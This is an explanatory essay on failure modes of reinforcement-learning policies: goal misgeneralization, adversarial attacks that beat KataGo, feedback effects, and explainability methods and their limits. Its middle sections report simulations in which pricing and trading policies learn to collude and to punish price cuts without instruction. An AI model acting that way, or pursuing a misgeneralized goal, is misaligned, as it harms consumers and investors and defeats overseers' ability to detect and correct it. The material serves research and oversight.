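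More varied training helps. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the CoinRun policy went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese somewhere within one corner region of a maze game, the policy kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Designers therefore can't easily tell in advance how much variety they need.

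A more recent remedy looks for the missing variety automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, start from the fact that standard training maximizes the average return, which hides rare cases. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 1,000, and a maze is worth at most 1 point. A policy that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average, and training may well stop with a gap that small. Their method uses *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible return in a particular maze:

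G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the maze, V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in that maze, and the maximum is over all policies π′. While the policy trains, a second program, the adversary, searches for mazes where the policy's regret is high and trains it on more of them. The corner-running policy has no regret in the usual mazes but up to 1 point in the unusual ones, so the adversary keeps choosing those until the policy goes to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets the worst-case regret within a small margin of its minimum, the policy's average return will be within the same margin of the best possible on any mix of mazes from that set.

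Actual training doesn't always get that close. In the corner-cheese game, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods avoided this at 1%. The strongest version worked at every nonzero proportion the researchers tried, down to one maze in 100,000. But it relied on calculating the best possible score exactly, which few real problems allow. A practical version estimates that score from the best result so far. In a harder game with keys and chests, this version did worse than standard training, apparently because the policy had rarely scored well in the unusual levels, so the estimates of regret there were too low.

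The method also assumes that the simulator can produce the unusual cases and that the reward is correct in them. The second assumption may fail in a real plant, where designers could easily have failed to consider what the reward should be in a very rare state.

One level with the coin in the middle would probably have exposed the CoinRun failure, which no number of extra levels with the coin at the right-hand end could have done. The hard part is knowing to move the coin. Designers can foresee this type of failure, since it needs only varied training and some feature that correlates with the reward, and Langosco and colleagues expect both in almost every real problem. Designers can also list the things that never vary independently in their simulator. For example, if server load always rises with the outdoor temperature, the policy may learn to respond to the temperature instead of the load,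 and nobody will notice until a heavy load arrives on a cold night.

### Strong average play hides weak spots

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

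The first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. But when they trained an attacker against the protected version, it led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

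More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the ring attack still won most games. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, the number of steps the look-ahead takes for each move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% (50 games) |
| 10 million | 72% (50 games) |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on an expensive home computer.

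The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

Self-play is a likely reason for the weakness. Both sides in a training game make the same misjudgements, so if the policy rates an endangered ring of stones as safe, neither side will attack it, and the games will contain little to correct the mistake. Idealized self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has far too many positions for real training to reach that ideal.

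KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon won almost nothing, but it recovered after further training against the new version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design, in case the old design was to blame. New attackers beat all of them:

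| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

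These figures come from different attackers, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The defences made attacks harder, though. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with a differently shaped group of stones inside it. A person who understands the trick can handle all the variations about equally easily, but the networks seem to learn each one separately. It was easy to defend against a known attack, but the next variation often worked.

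Ordinary testing was unlikely to find these weaknesses. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses until an opponent was trained to look for them. The designers could have foreseen this type of failure, though nobody could reasonably have been expected to predict the ring. Researchers had long known that small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, and in 2020 they had trained opponents that beat simulated robots.

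The danger is greatest for policies with real opponents, such as those that trade shares, because a competitor can profit from a weak spot. A policy that runs a cooling plant has no such opponent, but an unusual combination of weather and faults could expose a weak spot by chance.

### The policy changes the system it acts on

A policy can also go wrong because its own actions alter the conditions it learned in. Lambert and colleagues, whose article draws on the white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), distinguish three types of feedback and use a thermostat to explain them:

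- In *control feedback*, the next action depends on the latest measurement. The thermostat turns on the furnace when the room gets cold.
- In *behavioural feedback*, the results of past actions change the policy. A smart thermostat studies earlier temperatures and learns to heat more aggressively in winter.
- In *exogenous feedback*, the actions change things outside the designers' model, and those changes come back to affect the system. The people in the house start to dress differently or use their appliances differently, which alters the temperatures that the thermostat measures.

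Freezing a policy ends its behavioural feedback but not its exogenous feedback, because people can still respond to the policy. Training usually treats the probabilities of what happens next as fixed, but these responses can change them. Lambert and colleagues give the example of a news site whose policy recommends the articles that get the most clicks. The designers treat the supply of articles as fixed, but editors notice what the site promotes and start writing clickbait.

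When several policies share a system, each becomes part of the others' surroundings. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, studied a simple version of this at RAND, a US research organization. In their simulated electricity grid, generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply consumers, choose how much demand to take on. Everyone's payoff falls when supply and demand don't match. At each step one operator may pick a new setting a, with a probability proportional to

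exp(T · u(a))

where u(a) is the operator's payoff and T sets how strongly the choice favours high payoffs. Operators therefore usually choose well but occasionally make a bad choice.

In the most important test, "AI-enabled" operators could consider every setting, while the others considered only settings close to their current one. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level of adoption, from one AI-enabled operator of each type to twelve. With only a few AI-enabled operators, the grid's total welfare rose and stayed high. With more, it rose faster, but more of the runs then moved towards a much worse state that tended to persist. The level of adoption at which the grid becomes unstable is unclear, because the paper describes six of each type as stable in one passage and unstable in another.

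The slide happens because an operator with the full range of settings sometimes makes a mistake so large that the next operator may be unable to make up for it, whereas an operator with a narrow range makes only small mistakes. When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI-enabled operators to nearby settings as well, the grid avoided the worst state but performed less well than it had with a few unrestricted AI-enabled operators. Separate tests gave AI-enabled operators other advantages, such as faster decisions and more reliable connections, and none of these caused a similar slide.

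The result occurs because the simulated operators without AI have too little room to compensate. RAND's summary for general readers instead says those operators struggle to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the simulated operators don't interpret anyone's moves.

This is weak evidence about real grids. The simulations contain no learned policies, only operators with longer or shorter lists of options. The researchers also couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. In their version of it, where every operator has the full list, some runs entered the bad state before the researchers had introduced any difference between AI and non-AI operators. RAND released the study as a working paper, without formal peer review. The study still makes a plausible case that a feature that helps its first few users can harm everyone once it is common.

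Testing one policy alone would miss a failure like this, and Tapia and colleagues warn that early successes could hide problems that come with wider adoption. A useful test would include many operators and the ways people might react, which the testers would partly have to guess. Designers can foresee that people and other policies will respond, even when they can't say how. For example, pricing policies that each work as designed may learn to collude. Lambert and colleagues accept that exogenous feedback is hard to predict and propose that developers keep a *Reward Report*, which records what the system optimizes, whom it affects and how it will be maintained. Its change log would continue after release, so that someone is responsible for noticing when conditions no longer match those the designers had in mind. It is a separate question whether foreseeing the type of failure is enough to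 make designers blameworthy for a particular harm.

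## Can trading and pricing policies learn to collude?

In simulations, pricing and trading policies can learn to collude. Policies trained separately, with no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate, have repeatedly earned more than they would under competition. Evidence from real markets is much thinner. The best-known field study, of German petrol stations, relied on guesses about which stations used pricing software. This matters for accountability because competition law is mainly concerned with agreements between people, and the simulated collusion involves no such agreement.

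### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program sells its own version of a product that costs 1 to make, and both choose a new price every period. If each program maximized its immediate profit given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge roughly 1.9.

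The programs choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states and each program must learn a table of 3,375 values. Each program's reward is its own profit. The programs start with random prices and experiment less over time. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and treated learning as finished once neither program's policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

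They measured the result as a share of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per seller after learning, πᴺ is the profit under competition and πᴹ is the profit under monopoly. Suppose each seller would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, and the sellers actually earn an average of 140. Then Δ = (140 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.8, so they have captured 80% of the possible gain. Δ doesn't measure the size of that gain, so if monopoly profit were only 101, a profit of 100.8 would also score 0.8.

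Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of exploration, Δ averaged between 0.7 and 0.9. But high prices alone don't prove collusion, because two bad programs might have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. Economists usually reserve the word for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. To look for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs' strategies had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies again.

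The other program retaliated by cutting its own price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the first cut. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The program that cut first typically lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profits, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

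Two results suggest that the programs were punishing the price cut, not just returning to a resting point as any stable system does after a disturbance. When the forced cut was small, both prices fell further in the next period before they recovered, which is odd for a system that is merely settling down but consistent with punishment. And when the researchers made punishment useless, most of the extra profit disappeared. Programs with no memory of past prices, and programs that gave little weight to future profits, did only slightly better than the coarse price list alone would explain. At a discount factor of 0.35, for example, Δ was 0.16, and rounding to the nearest available price could account for about 0.12 of that.

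Adding sellers weakened collusion but didn't end it. In the researchers' main setting, Δ was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Early laboratory experiments with people found that silent collusion was rare among three sellers and almost absent among four, although some later experiments found levels closer to the programs'. Random swings in demand lowered Δ to 0.80, and larger swings lowered it to 0.70.

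The order of moves also matters somewhat. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* reports a similar experiment in which the sellers took turns changing their prices. With few possible prices to choose from, the programs could learn collusive equilibria, in which neither seller gains by changing its policy alone. As the number of possible prices grew, the programs more often ended up in price cycles, with prices still above the competitive level.

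### A market where traders can't see each other

A seller can look up a rival's price, but a trader on an exchange usually can't tell who sent which order. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated financial market to test whether collusion could arise despite this. They released the latest version as a working paper in July 2025, before peer review was complete.

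A new asset appears in each period, such as an option that is about to expire, and its true value becomes public at the end of the period. Four kinds of participant trade it:

- *Informed traders*, two in the main version, receive the exact value of the asset before they trade. They stand for hedge funds and trading firms with good forecasts, and the learned policy decides only how heavily to trade on the forecast.
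- *Noise traders* buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the value, such as a need for cash.
- *Information-insensitive investors* buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, whatever the asset is worth this time. Some small investors who follow price charts behave like this.
- A *market maker* sees the combined orders of the informed and noise traders and sets the price. It weighs the cost of holding a large position against the cost of setting an inaccurate price.

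An informed trader that buys x units of an asset worth v at price p earns (v − p)x. Buying pushes the price up towards v, so each unit the traders buy makes all the others less profitable. Suppose the asset is worth 24 more than its average price, and each unit the informed traders buy raises the price by 1. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the noise traders:

| Orders of the two traders | Rise in price | Profit of each trader |
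|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 (competition) | 16 | 64 and 64 |
| 6 and 6 (collusion) | 12 | 72 and 72 |
| 9 and 6 (one breaks ranks) | 15 | 81 and 54 |

Dou and colleagues define collusion by two features: traders earn more by holding back than they would under competition, and each could gain for one period, at the others' expense, by trading heavily. Their definition doesn't mention intent.

Dou and colleagues use the same measure, Δ, and find that it is about 0.75 in one of their main settings. In the example, that would mean a profit of 70 instead of 64, a gain of about 9%. The paper itself reports profits about 10% above the competitive level. The same simulation result can therefore be described as "75% of the way to a cartel" or "10% more profit", although the first sounds more alarming.

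Q-learning programs replace the informed traders. Each one observes the asset's current value, the previous asset's value and the previous price, and chooses among 15 order sizes. Its reward is its own profit. It has no information about the orders of the other trader or the noise traders, and no model of how the market produces its profit. The programs still reached collusive profits, in two ways.

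### Collusion through prices

When noise trading is light and there are many information-insensitive investors, the price shows how heavily the informed traders have been trading. If the last asset was worth much more than average but its price rose only moderately, both traders must have held back. If the price rose sharply, at least one of them probably traded heavily. A trader can therefore hold back as long as prices move moderately, and trade heavily after a sharp move. Economists call this a *price-trigger strategy* and worked out in the 1980s how rational firms could use one.

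The Q-learning programs arrived at something similar without reasoning about each other at all. Dou and colleagues explain it like this:

1. At first the programs choose at random. Heavy trading earns more than light trading against a random opponent, so its estimated value rises.
2. As random choices become rarer, both programs trade heavily against each other. Profits fall, and so does the estimated value of heavy trading in every state.
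3. After periods in which the price moved moderately, light trading eventually has the higher estimate. Both programs start to trade lightly in those states, which keeps the next price moderate and brings the same kind of state back.
4. After a sharp price move, heavy trading still has the higher estimate, so both programs return to it for a while. The effect is a punishment for whoever caused the move.

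The researchers checked this by adding a surprise order from the noise traders, which the programs couldn't distinguish from heavy trading by the other program. On average, a surprise equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on later trading. Surprises of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off about equally heavy trading in the next period and a weaker reaction in the period after that, which is the pattern a threshold would produce.

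They also stopped the programs from observing the previous price. Punishment then became impossible, and Δ dropped to zero. This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper, because it shows that the extra profit depended on that information.

### Collusion through a learning bias

Price triggers fail when noise trading is heavy, because informed traders can then infer little from the price about each other's trades. They also fail when there are few information-insensitive investors, because the market maker then tries harder to work out the asset's value from the orders. Informed traders respond by trading cautiously to protect their advantage, so noise again dominates the price. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational traders cannot collude through price triggers in either situation.

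The programs still earned collusive profits there because of an error in their learning, which corrected profit estimates that were too high but not ones that were too low. In the example, a trader could earn 81 by ordering 9 units while the other orders 6. With noise, a single attempt might bring in far more or far less. After some bad luck, the program's estimate for the large order might drop to 50. That is below the 72 it expects from the small order, so it stops placing large orders and gets no new results that could correct the estimate. After good luck, the estimate might rise to 110, but then the program keeps placing large orders and the estimate comes back down.

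Noise affects the profit on large orders more than on small ones, so the programs drop large orders more often. Dou and colleagues call this *over-pruning*. Both programs end up trading lightly, and each profits because the other does too.

To confirm that no punishment was involved, the researchers forced one program to trade heavily for a period. That program earned more and the other lost money, just as in the low-noise market. But the other program did not respond, and the first immediately returned to light trading, even though it could have profited again by trading heavily. The researchers call the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity".

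| | Price triggers | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Light noise trading and many information-insensitive investors | Heavy noise trading, or few information-insensitive investors |
| Reaction when one trader breaks ranks | Heavy trading by both, mainly in the next period | None |
| Effect of more noise trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of valuing future profit more | More collusion | Almost none |
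| Who loses, in the main simulations | Information-insensitive investors lose 108 per period; noise traders roughly break even | With heavy noise, information-insensitive investors lose 88 and noise traders 20 |

Each informed trader earns about 54 in both columns of the last row, so an outsider who looked only at profits could not tell the two mechanisms apart.

Both harm the rest of the market in similar ways. Prices become less accurate because informed traders reveal less of what they know when they trade. In the invented example, the price moves 16 of the 24 points towards the true value under competition but only 12 under collusion. Liquidity also falls, which in this model means a random order leaves the market maker with a larger position to carry. Dou and colleagues varied the number of informed traders from two to nine and found that collusion generally weakened as the number rose,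 while liquidity and accuracy recovered.

### How far do the simulations carry?

The most obvious difficulty is how long the programs take to learn. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 periods for the programs to settle. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed it every minute about 19 months. The trading simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. Fast trading wouldn't shorten this much, because each period in the model ends with an asset expiring and its value becoming public, and options aren't issued to expire every millisecond.

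Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel's *Artificial Collusion* examined how Q-learning reaches these results and found "no immediate reason for alarm". A later version argues that the algorithm can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that don't matter to a firm seeking profit. It also objects that the simulated competitors are committed to the same algorithm. Real firms could choose different software, change it at any time, or switch it off after poor results.

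Defenders have two replies to the objection that learning takes too long. First, Calvano and colleagues point out that prices start to rise long before learning is complete. They also chose algorithms that learn slowly by design. Second, firms need not train in the live market. Dou and colleagues write that hedge funds often train such policies in simulated markets first, where millions of periods take only computing time.

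I think the simulator reply is the more important of the two, but it has its own problem. A policy that learns to cooperate in a simulator learns to do so with the simulated opponent. Calvano and colleagues found that the details of cooperation varied greatly between pairs of programs, depending on each pair's history. A policy may therefore not respond cooperatively to the prices of an unfamiliar opponent in the live market. The risk of collusion is presumably higher if two firms train against the same simulated opponent or buy from the same supplier.

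Using identical algorithms does appear to help firms collude. In an earlier version of their paper, from March 2025, Dou and colleagues call it "instrumental, though not necessary." They suggest that firms would avoid better algorithms anyway, because rivals would respond with better ones until nobody made much profit. This is hard to believe when the collusion comes from the learning bias, because a firm whose rival never reacts can take the extra profit every period and has a strong reason to upgrade before someone else does.

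Another objection is that the high profits may come from too little exploration. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated simple learning programs that buy and store a good, and applied the simulation to batteries on an electricity market. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could explain this better than any sophisticated strategy.

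For the pricing experiment, the evidence is mostly against that explanation. In Calvano and colleagues' main setting, about half of the sessions ended with each program playing the best possible response to the other, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of their possible payoff. For trading in noisy markets, however, Dou and colleagues themselves found something close to that explanation. They still think the bias matters, because it is a general feature of reinforcement learning and its victims lose money whether or not the programs are clever. But a mistake is less durable than a punishment scheme, since a better algorithm can exploit a mistake, while a trader facing price triggers gains nothing lasting by deviating.

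Tests have covered only somewhat richer algorithms. Dou and colleagues found that price-trigger collusion became stronger when the programs could observe more of the market's history, and that their results held when the market maker was also a Q-learning program. They also tried traders that learned their own learning rate. All of these programs still use tables of values. The paper leaves state-of-the-art neural-network methods and markets modelled on real data to future work, and it does not test live systems such as RBC's Aiden.

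### Petrol stations in Germany

The main field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). German petrol stations must report their price changes to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that bought it, so they treated a station as an adopter if its behaviour changed abruptly, for example if it began to change prices more often or react faster to a rival.

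Profit margins rose after adoption at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. Markets with two stations provide stronger evidence, because margins there didn't change when only one station adopted but rose when both did, by 28% according to a 2020 version of the study. The rise began only about a year after both had adopted, which would fit slow learning.

Better demand forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it would also benefit a station with no competitor. Adoption was not random, though, and a station might have bought the software when its margins were about to change for other reasons. To address this, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt the software from its parent brand's adoption elsewhere, which helps if the brand's decision is unrelated to local conditions.

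The study can't show what the algorithms did. The software may have used reinforcement learning, or it may have followed a fixed rule such as matching any price cut within minutes, which also makes price cuts pointless. Two neighbouring stations may have bought from the same supplier. Nobody could make one station cut its price and watch how the other's policy responded, as Calvano and colleagues did in their simulation. So the study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but much weaker evidence that policies learned to collude by themselves.

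### Why the law looks for an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Neither law makes a high price illegal just because competitors charge it too. Two petrol stations on the same road can watch each other's signs, each conclude that a price war would be unwise, and keep their prices high without breaking either law.

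A court can order competitors to stop meeting or exchanging messages, but it can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' public prices. Communication has also been a useful warning sign, because people usually find it hard to sustain collusion without it. Enforcement therefore concentrates on communication and evidence of shared intent, as Dou and colleagues note, but learned policies may produce the same harm without either.

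Some critics object to the word "collusion" here. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. The objection is reasonable as a point about ordinary language and current law, but it doesn't settle whether the law should change, because investors who trade at worse prices lose the same amount whatever the conduct is called. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), which simulates pricing with deep reinforcement learning, separates the question of whether existing cartel rules cover such conduct from the question of whether lawmakers should expand them.

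Intent could also lie with the people who chose the software. A manager who picks a pricing policy because tests showed that it punishes price cuts has made a deliberate choice, even if no competitor knows about it. That may be blameworthy, but one firm's private choice is not an agreement with another firm.

### RealPage and shared software

Shared pricing software is an easier case for the law. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave the company confidential information about their leases and that it used this information to recommend rents to all of them. Lawyers call such an arrangement *hub and spoke*. The competitors need not talk to each other because each deals with the same company in the middle.

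The RealPage case involves contracts and data transfers that investigators can examine, and people who knew that their competitors used the same service. It doesn't depend on whether the software learned by trial and error. In November 2025 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement would require RealPage to stop using competing landlords' confidential data to calculate current rents, and to use such data for training its models only if it is at least 12 months old.

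This remedy would not affect the programs in the pricing experiment, which used no confidential data and observed only each other's past prices. However, Dou and colleagues suggest that if trading firms build on similar underlying models, the supplier of those models may act as a hub even when the firms share no data through it.

### Rules for designs and rules for results

One group of proposals would restrict the algorithms themselves. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms with properties that support collusion, whether or not the firms had made an agreement. Investigators could look for those properties by feeding an algorithm different price histories and recording its responses. The forced price cut in the pricing experiment is a test of this kind, which would be much easier to run on software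 than on a person who sets prices.

Such a test would catch price triggers but miss the learning bias, which involves no punishment. A simpler rule that limits a trading policy's memory or complexity, so that it can't learn to punish, could even do harm. Dou and colleagues warn that cruder learning could make over-pruning worse, which would replace one form of collusion with the other. Abada and Lambin suggest intervening during training instead. In their simulations, a regulator that did so could steer the programs towards better results for society.

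Other proposals look at what a policy did in the market. Regulators can't calculate Δ directly, because outside a simulation nobody knows exactly what profits competition or monopoly would have produced. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes checking a seller's records for regret, which means testing whether the seller could consistently have earned more by charging different prices, given what its competitors charged at the time. A firm that is really competing should have little regret.

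This should in principle detect both mechanisms, since in both each trader could earn more for a period by deviating from the shared behavior. It would also flag a firm that was merely bad at setting prices, and the regulator would need reliable information about the firm's costs. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to hold a firm responsible for software that recognizes a price war would be unprofitable and keeps its price where it is, since human managers may lawfully do the same.

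## Can anyone explain why a policy acted as it did?

Researchers in *explainable reinforcement learning* can often work out which readings influenced a policy's action, or what the policy would have done if one reading had been different. It is much harder to show that an explanation matches the calculation that produced the action. Few researchers have tested explanations on people, although the main reason to want explanations is to help people supervise a policy.

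### What to explain, and to whom

Saulières surveyed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of actions or a single action. In a cooling plant run by a learned policy, someone might ask when the policy usually starts the second chiller, why the plant used so much electricity between 02:00 and 05:00 on Tuesday, or why the second chiller started at 14:05.

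The survey counts 176 works explaining whole policies, 90 explaining single actions and only 13 explaining sequences of actions. Saulières suspects this imbalance comes from earlier research on classifiers, which label one picture or record at a time and so have no sequences to explain. The shortage of work on sequences is a problem for accident investigation, because an accident can develop over dozens of actions that each look reasonable.

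The right explanation also depends on who needs it. An operator needs one quickly. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) describes decisions in control rooms for power grids, railways and air traffic. Each decision on a power grid has a *last time to decide*, the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. If an overloaded power line will disconnect itself at 14:20 and the remedy takes 12 minutes, the operator must decide by 14:08, so an explanation that takes until 14:10 to read comes too late.

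An engineer who plans to retrain the policy may have days to study it, and wants to know how it behaves in general, including in situations that have not come up yet. An investigator also has time, but usually has to explain particular past actions, often to people with a reason to dispute the explanation.

### A decision tree that imitates the policy

One approach is to train a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the opaque policy. The most common form is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. The obvious way to build a tree is to fit it to records of what the policy does, but a small mistake can then lead the tree into states that the policy never visits and the records don't cover.

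Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this in an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Run the original policy and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Draw a training set from the records, favouring states in which a bad action would be expensive, and train a tree on it.
3. Put the tree in control and record the states it reaches. Look up what the original policy would have done in each one, and add these examples to the records.
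4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the best tree.

The weight of a state in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return that the original policy expects from state s, and the minimum is the value of the worst action there. On a mild night the worst action might cost 0.2, and in a heatwave with a failed pump it might cost 40. The heatwave state is then 200 times as likely to enter the training set.

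In the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that matched the original network's perfect score. An older algorithm without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

A person can follow a single path through the 769-node tree, since it has at most 16 questions, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. The questions make sense only because the researchers first converted the screen into numbers such as the ball's position and speed. A tree of questions about individual pixels would be no easier to understand than the network.

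### What 98% fidelity leaves out

A tree can perform well and still be a poor guide to the policy it imitates. *MoËT* (2019), which introduces another tree-based surrogate, distinguishes reward, which indicates how well the surrogate performs, from *fidelity*, which indicates how close it is to the original policy. Fidelity usually means how often the surrogate and the policy choose the same action.

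Suppose a tree has 98% fidelity to a cooling policy that makes 288 decisions a day. It gives the wrong action about six times a day, or 2,100 times a year. This may be harmless if the errors occur on ordinary afternoons when two settings are almost equally good. But if one decision in 200 is made in a dangerous state, such as a pump failure in hot weather, the tree could be wrong in every one of those states and still reach 98% overall by being right about 98.5% of the time elsewhere.

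Engineers could catch this by measuring fidelity separately in dangerous states, if they have enough examples of those states. Normal operation may produce very few, so engineers would probably have to generate more in a simulator.

Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a policy starts in the middle of a corridor, and its best plan is to walk left and turn off just before the end to collect a large reward. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the policy everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. In a version with 30 time steps, its fidelity would be about 97%. Another surrogate that always walks right disagrees with the policy almost everywhere, but collects a reward nearly as large at the other end.

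VIPER's weighting makes such failures less likely because it concentrates on states where mistakes have serious consequences, but the tree can still differ from the network in important ways. In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues found that their tree could miss the ball near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't have that flaw, but they could not tell whether the network had other flaws. A proof about the tree's behaviour therefore doesn't automatically apply to the network.

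Even if the tree and the policy always choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons. If temperature and server load always rose together in the records, a tree that uses only temperature could match a policy that uses only load. The explanation "it started the chiller because the day was hot" would then be wrong.

### Policies that people can read from the start

Engineers can avoid the fidelity problem by putting a readable policy in control. Saulières lists 54 works that train such policies directly, as rules, trees, equations, short programs and other forms. In one, researchers trained a decision tree with methods normally used for neural networks, then converted it into yes-or-no questions. The tree performed well compared with a small neural network and was easier to interpret in a user study.

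When a policy is made of explicit rules, the rule that produced an action explains it, and explanations of this type get no better than that. But such a policy can still be hard to read. Saulières describes one design that needs so many logical clauses that it becomes hard to interpret. A harder task may also need a much larger decision tree. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned a slightly lower reward than the neural network (4,014 against 4,189).

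People can read a learned rule without knowing why training produced it. If the rule starts the second pump at 8 °C, anyone can see the threshold, but nobody chose it, and the reason for it lies somewhere in the reward and the training data.

### Heat maps and the stories people tell about them

When the state is a picture, researchers often use a *saliency map*, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the action. They can make one by blurring a small patch, measuring how much the policy's output changes, and repeating this across the picture. Other methods work out the effect from the network's internal calculations, or build in a component that weights regions of the picture.

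Saliency maps are easy to over-interpret. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers in which other researchers had used the maps to make a total of 46 claims about policies' behaviour. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the policy had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that a policy had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

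Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the game and checking whether the saliency map changed as it should if the explanation were right. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. One well-known explanation is that policies learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting didn't reliably move with it, which doesn't fit a policy that has learned to aim at tunnels wherever they are.

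Their other tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. The researchers froze the score, ran it backwards, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes affected the policy's results to different degrees, usually because the player died earlier, but the highlighting hardly changed. The maps correctly indicated that the score mattered, but gave almost no information about how the policy used it.

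The last explanation was that the policy monitors nearby enemies. It looked convincing on screen, but the researchers found no meaningful relationship between an enemy's distance and how strongly it was highlighted, even when they moved the enemies themselves.

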